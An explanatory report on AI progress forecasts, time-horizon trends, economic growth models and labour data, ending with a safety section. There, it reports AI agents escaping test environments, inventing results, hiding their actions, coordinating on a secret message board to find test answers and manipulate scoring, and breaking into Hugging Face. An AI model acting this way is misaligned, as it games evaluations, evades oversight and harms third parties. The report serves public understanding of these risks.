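If the benchmark horizon doubles every 105 days (b = 105) and the gap between benchmarks and real work doubles every year, the horizon on real work doubles every 147 days (d = 147). If the gap also doubled every 105 days, the horizon on real work wouldn't grow. The next table starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and applies the 33-fold gap to the 50 per cent horizon.

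| | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Real work, if the gap stays at 33 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Real work, if the gap starts at 33 and doubles every year | August 2029 | January 2031 |

At 50 per cent success, the gap may be smaller than a factor of 33. OpenAI's agents have a 50 per cent horizon of around two hours on real tasks, while GPT-6 Astra has one of a working week on METR's tasks. That is about 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings. Both horizons are rough, and OpenAI's staff may not have been using GPT-6 Astra.

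The dates also vary with the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. Closing that gap would take five to seven doublings, or another 18 to 23 months at the faster rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A forecast of "month-long tasks in 2027" therefore applies to programming and similar work, and month-long office tasks that involve clicking through unfamiliar software could come years later.

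### Steady progress to 2030

Small differences in the rate lead to very different horizons by the end of the decade. The table extends the March 2026 estimate to the end of 2030, with and without a slowdown in the growth of computing power. In the slowdown case, a leading company's compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year starting in March 2028, so each doubling of the horizon takes about 50% longer.

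| Doubling time | 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 105 days throughout | About 840 working years |
| 105 days, then 159 days from March 2028 | About 86 working years |
| 7 months throughout | About 2.4 working years |
| 7 months, then 10.6 months from March 2028 | About 9 working months |

Even the slowest of these goes beyond the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario, in which AI completes many month-long professional tasks in 2030. That scenario fits the old seven-month rate only if AI has to succeed at the tasks 80 per cent of the time, or if it does worse on real work than on benchmarks.

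A horizon of 840 working years is hard to interpret. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, but 840 years of work is too much for one person. A project of that size needs hundreds of people who divide up the work and keep changing the plan. Some time before 2030, the faster projection therefore stops describing anything METR could measure. A safer conclusion is that, at this rate, the length of a software task would no longer limit AI, and other weaknesses would matter more.

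Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a longer-range forecast that allows for such weaknesses. It defines AGI as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The time-horizon trend points to the earlier dates. The later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, or for AI that can't learn and remember well enough on the job. The essay gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields within four years of AGI.

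These probabilities are probably out of date. The author mostly deferred to the timelines of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and preferred the later dates of its member Eli Lifland. In November, Lifland and the rest of the team moved their forecasts much closer.

### Why "no explosion" doesn't mean "not soon"

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues projected that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 if AI progress continued at its recent pace without speeding up any further. This came close to testing the common assumption that AI able to take over AI research must be decades away without an intelligence explosion.

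They compared that result with several other methods.

| What they extended or modelled | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The extra research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
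| The team's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings for November | February 2027 |

The first three leave out further speed-up from automation, and none of them gives a date later than mid-2028. The full model includes that speed-up and gives the earliest date. When the team also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to be only a 1.2-fold acceleration, the date moved later, because that implied slower growth.

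The "recent pace" in the first method is already the faster one that METR found at Anthropic. If progress fell back to half that pace, roughly where it was before October 2025, the remaining distance would take twice as long. The July 2027 estimate would then move only to March 2028, and the September 2027 estimate only to July 2028. The early date therefore depends less on the acceleration lasting than on how close AI already is to the milestone and whether the missing skills improve as steadily as the others.

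Someone can therefore reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect AI to take over AI research within two years. Whether an explosion follows depends on the returns to research.

### What a forecast of "research taste" takes for granted

Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum writer ronbodkin (2026) reports that in the AI Futures team's model, AI's taste rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste among human researchers follows a bell curve, only about one in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average. An AI with the taste of a median researcher would reach that level in a year at the 2025 pace, or in six months at twice that pace.

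One assumption is AI's starting level of research taste. In the median run of the full model matched to METR's findings, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This looks generous given the public evidence. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, whereas a median researcher would presumably produce at least one useful design. METR tested public models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may be better.

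The forecast also assumes a steady rise. METR's ratings for test design improved in a year, but they don't show how far AI moved on the human scale. Taste is also much harder to check than programming, because it may take months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing.

Ronbodkin split taste into two skills to see how much this matters. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale. AI can practise this, because running the large experiment shows whether it was right. The second is knowing whether a better score means a better model for real use, which is much harder to check. In ronbodkin's main case, the first skill improves by three standard deviations a year, as before, but the second by only half of one. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve at the faster rate.

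Making the harder skill improve six times more slowly thus delays the result by only 20 months, because everything else keeps speeding up. Ronbodkin chose the figure of half a standard deviation instead of measuring it, and a skill that barely improved could delay the result much longer. Even so, a sceptic of the 2027 dates has to argue more than that AI lags on judgement, since a lag that slowly closes only moves the date to the end of the decade.

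### Objections to the November forecast

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the staff polls behind the uplift method, in which staff put the speed-up from AI at about twelvefold. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experimental compute, to going without frontier AI. He suspects that the researchers would reject those trades.

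OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By its estimate, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10 to 12 per cent faster. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not much larger. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and OpenAI may have gained less than Anthropic. Even so, asking researchers what they would give up seems better than asking them to estimate the speed-up directly, because it makes them think about the work AI doesn't speed up.

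This weakens the uplift extrapolation more than the others. If Anthropic's staff overstate their uplift by the same factor every time, the estimated growth rate is still correct, but the starting point is too high, so the milestone arrives later than mid-2028.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR studied only AI research at Anthropic, so its findings are no evidence that automation would spread quickly from research to medicine, law and every other white-collar field. Lifland and colleagues' forecast requires that quick spread, since they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. People with longer timelines usually doubt it, because AI would need data from each field that research inside an AI company can't supply. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to be less confident in the forecast for white-collar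 work than in the one for research.

He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, although its figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI labour already determined which company leads, a company with less of it should be falling behind.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He advises having a plan that works if it arrives in 2027 and a fallback in case it doesn't.

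### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures team has revised its forecasts in both directions since publishing the scenario in April 2025. In December that year, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. A main reason was that the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. METR later found this speedup to be unexpectedly high at Anthropic. As recently as August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

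When the team first graded the scenario, in early 2026, it found that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The lowest mark, 17 per cent, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, two of the scenario's authors explained that this speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. They had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025, and by the end of that year it had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start.

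Other measures soon caught up. At the first grading, company valuations had moved at 44 per cent of the expected speed, but a few months later they were close to the story's figure of a trillion dollars for April 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the story. By August, the team judged that events overall were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. In November, it concluded that the acceleration due to AI was running five months ahead.

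| Assumed pace compared with the story | When the story's superhuman AI researcher (August 2027) would arrive |
|---|---|
| 65 per cent | November 2028 |
| 70 per cent | August 2028 |
| 90 per cent | November 2027 |
| 100 per cent | August 2027 |

These dates stretch the 28 months from April 2025 to August 2027, which assumes that the scenario is as accurate about its later part as about its early part. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* mostly continues existing trends until early 2027, when AI leaps from good benchmark results to taking over most white-collar work. The reader argued that getting the first part right is therefore weak evidence for the second. The blog's author had similarly written that the explosive view and more cautious ones would not differ in their predictions until very capable AI arrived, but softened this to "not differ much" after one of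 the scenario's authors objected.

The objection is partly out of date, because the dispute over Anthropic's pace of research concerns the mechanism that drives the later part of the story. Revenue and valuations are weak evidence about that mechanism. A lasting rise in the pace of research would be evidence for it, and the story would have failed an important test if the pace had stayed flat.

### Did extending the trend beat expert judgement?

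Projections of benchmark progress were mostly accurate, provided the forecaster used the faster trend that began in 2024. Todd, who takes part in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

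| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030 (Todd) | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
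| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 per cent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that low test scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points. A score that goes from 2 to 4 per cent in six months would reach 32 per cent in another 18 if it kept doubling, but only 10 per cent if it kept gaining two points. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, he forecast more accurately.

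The time horizon shows how much depends on which trend one extends. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that AI would reach 80 per cent success on month-long tasks in about four years if the horizon doubled every 170 days. That implies a starting point of about 26 minutes. From there, the end of 2026 looks like this:

| Doubling time | 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the long-run rate | 2.3 hours |
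| 170 days, Greenblatt's assumption | 3.5 hours |
| 135 days, the rate he measured for 2025 | 6 hours |

In spring 2026, LEAP's experts forecast 3.4 hours, almost the same as an extrapolation of the old trend that anyone could have made eight months earlier. Both were too low. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track. The newest trend did better than the old trend and the experts.

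Epoch AI tested extrapolation more formally in April 2026 by fitting several kinds of curve to part of the historical data and checking how well each predicted the rest. Progress had accelerated on most of its measures, so a single straight line through the whole period would have been a poor basis for forecasts. But a forecaster in 2024 could not have known that the trend was about to change, and choosing the right trend takes judgement.

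Two predictions about the Mythos preview show the same problem on a smaller scale. Before METR published its result, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line through the capability scores and time horizons of 14 recent models and predicted a horizon of 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from the 12 hours of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, credited the new model with more than eight months of progress and predicted 87 hours. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours, with an upper limit of 55, fits the first prediction much better. But METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the exact match is partly luck.

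Extrapolation did worse on revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with combined revenue of $30 billion a year. Tripling that would have given $90 billion by the end of the year, the same figure the superforecasters expected, but the companies passed it in about seven months. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

Forecasters had no useful trend for when AI would solve famous mathematics problems, because it had never solved one. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which he had given only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems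 that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Most of these misses come from one surprise, that the faster trend of 2024 continued and then steepened, so they don't show that forecasters will always underestimate progress. If progress fell back to the old rate in 2027, many of the same people would probably overestimate it, because they had just corrected for being too cautious.

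Cautious forecasts have been most accurate about the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far it has had none. A forecast that economic output would rise in step with AI test scores would have been far too high.

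## What would steady progress do to the economy and to work?

If AI keeps improving at its current rate, it will probably add at most a few percentage points a year to economic growth in rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years. Most economists expect less. Forecasts of much faster growth assume that firms adopt AI almost as fast as it improves, or that AI eventually does every kind of work. So far the American data show enormous spending on AI, a small effect on output, and a shortage of white-collar jobs that AI may have caused.

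### Why better AI doesn't quickly become more output

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for slow change. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this last step is the slowest, and that a better model does little to speed it up.

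Electric motors took about 40 years to show up clearly in factory productivity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

Firms that adopt AI need similar investment. At a Harvard event in September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said companies have to reorganise their data and give AI the background knowledge it needs before it makes much difference. According to 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, McCrory described a "J-curve", in which companies pay for costly experiments first and see the returns later. Rinehart (2026) said in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that time saved on single tasks doesn't automatically raise a firm's productivity or its wages.

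AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this use filled only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer.

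Newer surveys also find that AI use is broad but shallow. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to put adoption at about 18 per cent of American firms at the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, taken at about the same time, in which 69 per cent of businesses said they used AI. The surveys probably reached different kinds of firms and counted different things as use. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

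Revenue is stronger evidence of fast adoption, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls AI perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. But in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion a year, only about 0.3 per cent of American output. If their revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach about 3 per cent in two more years.

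Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that AI has changed most workplaces very little, but AI may spread faster than electricity did. An AI agent that could learn a job by reading a firm's files and asking questions, as a new employee does, would require much less reorganisation from firms than electric motors did. Current models are still poor at learning on the job, and progress on that could increase adoption more than several further doublings of the time horizon.

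### If half of all work became nearly free

Even if firms adopted AI instantly, the economy couldn't grow as fast as AI improves while some necessary work still needed people. Suppose half of all work consists of tasks AI can do and half of tasks it can't, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. The cost of the AI tasks halves every year, and the people AI replaces move into the other half. Output per person, starting at 1, is then

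1 / (0.5 + 0.5c)

where c is the cost of the AI tasks compared with today.

| Year | Cost of AI tasks | Output | Growth over the previous year | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.33 | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.60 | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.78 | 11 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1.94 | 3 per cent | 97 per cent |
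| 10 | 1/1,024 | 2.00 | 0.1 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

AI keeps getting cheaper at the same exponential rate, yet growth nearly stops within a decade and output never more than doubles. As AI tasks get cheaper, further price cuts matter less because nearly all spending already goes to human work.

The ceiling limits how much output AI can add, but not how quickly. If the doubling took four years to spread through the economy, it would add an average of 19 per cent a year to output. Over 15 years it would add 4.7 per cent a year, and over 40 years 1.7 per cent.

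As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, the ceiling would be higher if cheap AI work could partly make up for scarce human work, or if people did fewer of the tasks. For growth to last, AI therefore has to spread into new kinds of work, not just get better at programming every year.

The example also assumes that displaced workers can do the work that remains. If none of them could, output wouldn't rise at all, because the tasks that still need people would have no more workers than before. Retraining therefore affects how much AI adds to the economy, as well as who benefits.

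### Why growth forecasts differ so much

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT. In 2024 he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years, 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent. That gave a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, used the same formula with different inputs and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The formula gives one point a year if, for example, AI affects 40 per cent of tasks and cuts their cost by a quarter.

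*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4, not future ones. By the end of 2025, people were also doing more work tasks with AI's help than Acemoglu had assumed: 5.7 per cent, according to the figure Todd used to score forecasts, against Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent. The two measures aren't quite the same, but Acemoglu's estimate is now best read as what the AI of 2024 could have done if it had never improved.

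The newest large survey of economists, by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about AI that improves. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* report the median forecasts for each of its scenarios.

| AI progress by 2030 | Annual US growth around 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
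|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0 per cent | 59.2 per cent |
| Moderate | 2.8 per cent | 57.0 per cent |
| Rapid | 3.5 per cent | 55.0 per cent |
| Economists' overall forecast | 2.5 per cent | 58 per cent |

In 2025, 62.6 per cent of adults were in the labour force. The economists attribute about half of the fall in this share under the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 25 per cent larger than in the economists' overall forecast. In the fixed-proportions example, making a fifth of all work free would produce the same gain. This is small for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, so the median economist must expect something other than AI's abilities to hold growth back. Respondents mentioned slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and trade wars. They were far from certain, and a typical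 80 per cent range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1 to 7 per cent. The AI experts in the survey had a higher median, at 5.3 per cent.

The survey closed before most of the surprises of 2026, but updating it for faster AI progress might not change the results much. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Even if everyone agreed on the current rate of AI progress, most of the dispute about growth would remain.

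In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to explode but consider annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10 per cent or more. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would require growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would require 16.6 per cent.

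They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less than the last because there aren't enough people to work with it. If machines can also do the people's work, that limit disappears, and output can buy machines that produce more output. But in practice, Moll and Imas argue, double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- fast automation across the whole economy
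- continued high spending on whatever gets automated
- customers for the output and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain
- explosive technological progress from automated research

The second condition fails in the worked example. The fifth would be hard to meet if AI progress continued at its current rate, although AI could still speed up research in fields such as medicine without an intelligence explosion.

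Anthropic's economists built a model in which growth can be modest or extreme, depending on how much cognitive work AI takes over by 2030 (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives projected American GDP in January 2030 as $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in a middle scenario called "substantial" and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. Starting from $31 trillion in January 2026, growth would average 2.0, 2.4, 4.1 and 9.4 per cent a year, respectively.

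Two earlier models follow automation further. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank human tasks by complexity and assume that AI automates the simpler ones first. In their baseline AGI scenario, AI takes 20 years to reach the most complex tasks. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds a feedback loop through investment, in which more output pays for more chips, more chips make AI more capable, and more capable AI automates more work, which raises output again. This loop can cause explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion, because it runs through investment across the whole economy instead of through AI research.

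| Forecast | Growth | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Adds 0.07 points a year | AI stays near its 2024 level and affects few tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Adds 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | The same formula with larger inputs |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | 3.5 per cent a year around 2050 | Very capable AI spreads slowly and meets shortages |
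| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 per cent a year for 10 to 15 years | People keep spending on what AI doesn't automate |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15 per cent a year by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work within four years |
| Korinek, 2024 | More than 18 per cent a year | AI can do all human work |
| GATE, 2025 | Double digits | Investment in chips keeps widening automation |

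Growth forecasts between 2.5 and 5 per cent fit the current-rate path best until the early 2030s. Faster growth would require firms to hand over work to AI far more quickly than they have so far, and robots to catch up with software. The low estimates from 2024 are too low for this path because they assume AI's abilities stay fixed.

### What the American data show in late 2026

Data centres have added less to American output than their cost suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) put the effect into the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He reports that the country spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and equipment, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. The spending above the earlier trend is 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one point of that buys imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. The build-out has therefore raised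 GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied it.

Furman's 2025 calculation gave a very different impression, suggesting that growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without data centres and related technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation simply left those categories out. The 2026 simulation subtracts imports and allows for the higher interest rates that AI spending causes, which hold back other investment such as housing. The simulation is the better guide to what the economy would have looked like without the boom.

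Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI, an effect that would last for a while even if AI turned out to be useless. If the spending and the share-price gains disappeared, Furman's model suggests that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and by a quarter of a point in the second.

A lasting gain has to come from productivity, and the evidence for that is weak. American output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this with a measure that removes the effects of added capital and of using workers and machines more intensively. By that measure, productivity rose by only 0.07 per cent. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI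 use explains little of the national pickup since 2022. Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that measured gains from AI lag behind the gains executives perceive. The J-curve is one possible explanation, because staff produce less while they reorganise a company for AI. But the J-curve could explain any disappointing result, so it can't be tested without a date by which productivity should turn upward. McCrory offers a start by calculating that current models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over the next decade.

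The job figures are more striking, though their cause is disputed. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work and skills, reported that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the total as about 31.9 million, 4.5 per cent below the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, firms are hiring fewer people, not laying off more.

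Some evidence suggests that AI is weakening the job market for young workers. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. An earlier study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer 2026) reports that the job market for some recent graduates, especially in computer science, is as bad as in a major recession.

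Other evidence fits less well with AI as the cause. White-collar employment began to fall a month after GPT-4's release, when the model could handle only software tasks that take a person a few minutes. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more plausible causes of that early decline, and the report's researchers say both may still be contributing. A Danish study found a similar fall in employment among young workers, but the fall wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. AI probably explains more of the weak hiring in 2026 than it did in 2023, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

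### Wages and the time to adjust

The human work that limits growth also keeps wages up. In the worked example, AI tasks end up costing almost nothing, so nearly all income goes to people doing the other half of the work, and average wages roughly double. This assumes competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost. If a few companies could charge much more than that, they would keep part of the gain. If land or energy were the scarce input instead of human work, the gain would go to the owners of the land or energy.

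In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how quickly automation advances relative to investment. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, while investment in machines makes their remaining work more productive. If some work is always too complex for AI, wages can rise indefinitely. If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse, and they may start falling before then if automation outpaces investment. Wages could therefore rise for years if AI progress continues at its current rate, and still fall later.

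Korinek and colleagues' newer model gives a less drastic result for 2030, even in its extreme scenario. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent, but GDP is 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Since 0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Tabarrok uses this result to argue that labour income needn't fall when labour's share does (*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, 2026). Some workers still lose a lot, however, because nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario. In the same model, when AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise depending on the industry (Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*).

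The speed of automation matters because retirement can absorb only a slow decline in jobs. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year. If AI eliminated half of today's jobs over 20 years, 2.5 per cent would disappear each year, so firms could in principle avoid layoffs by not replacing people who retire. If it took four years, 12.5 per cent would disappear each year, five times as many as retirement could absorb. Even the slower pace would hurt young people, who would find fewer openings while older workers kept their jobs. The hiring shortfall of 2026 resembles this pattern, whether or not AI caused it.

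Retirements also won't always happen in the occupations that are shrinking. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation within a decade. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one in seven of them could switch with little or no retraining, partly because roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require credentials or certificates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72 per cent of economists supported a retraining programme for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. They expected it to raise labour-force participation by one percentage point if AI progress is rapid, and gave it a 10 per cent chance of being adopted.

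## What would steady progress mean for safety and government?

Steady progress would be safer than a fast take-off mainly because people would have time to see AI fail and correct it. In 2026 people saw serious failures early, but AI kept improving faster than companies and governments responded. Some dangers also don't depend on acceleration, such as cyberattacks by people using AI and a slow loss of human influence over companies and governments.

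### Why a gradual path should be safer

Christiano argues for a slow take-off partly because weaker versions of a technology usually come before stronger ones, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. If this also holds for dangerous AI, a system that could do enormous damage will have weaker predecessors that try something similar and do little harm. Developers can study those failures and change their methods before they build the next generation.

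Gradual progress should also keep rival developers close in ability, so that others can match or examine what any one company's AI can do. Lawmakers can write rules for AI they have already seen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Warnings did come from weaker systems. In May 2026 METR published a report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

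In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes how thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well on an internal safety test. After finding the answers, they kept collaborating to understand and manipulate the scoring system, which might catch them cheating. OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, about two months before the attack, but the company didn't prevent it.

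Correcting the failure is harder than noticing it. Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a losing battle, because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motives stay the same. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in six months. To change the motives, developers need to know what produced them. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to read it. One of those agents had taken part in the hack. The researchers don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

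Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to 12 months a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that developers won't have fixed the motives by then, and the slow progress from May to July makes that assumption reasonable.

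The leading developers have stayed close, at least in their public models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November. But when competition is this close, a company that stops to repair a problem risks falling behind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

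### Did the law have time to follow?

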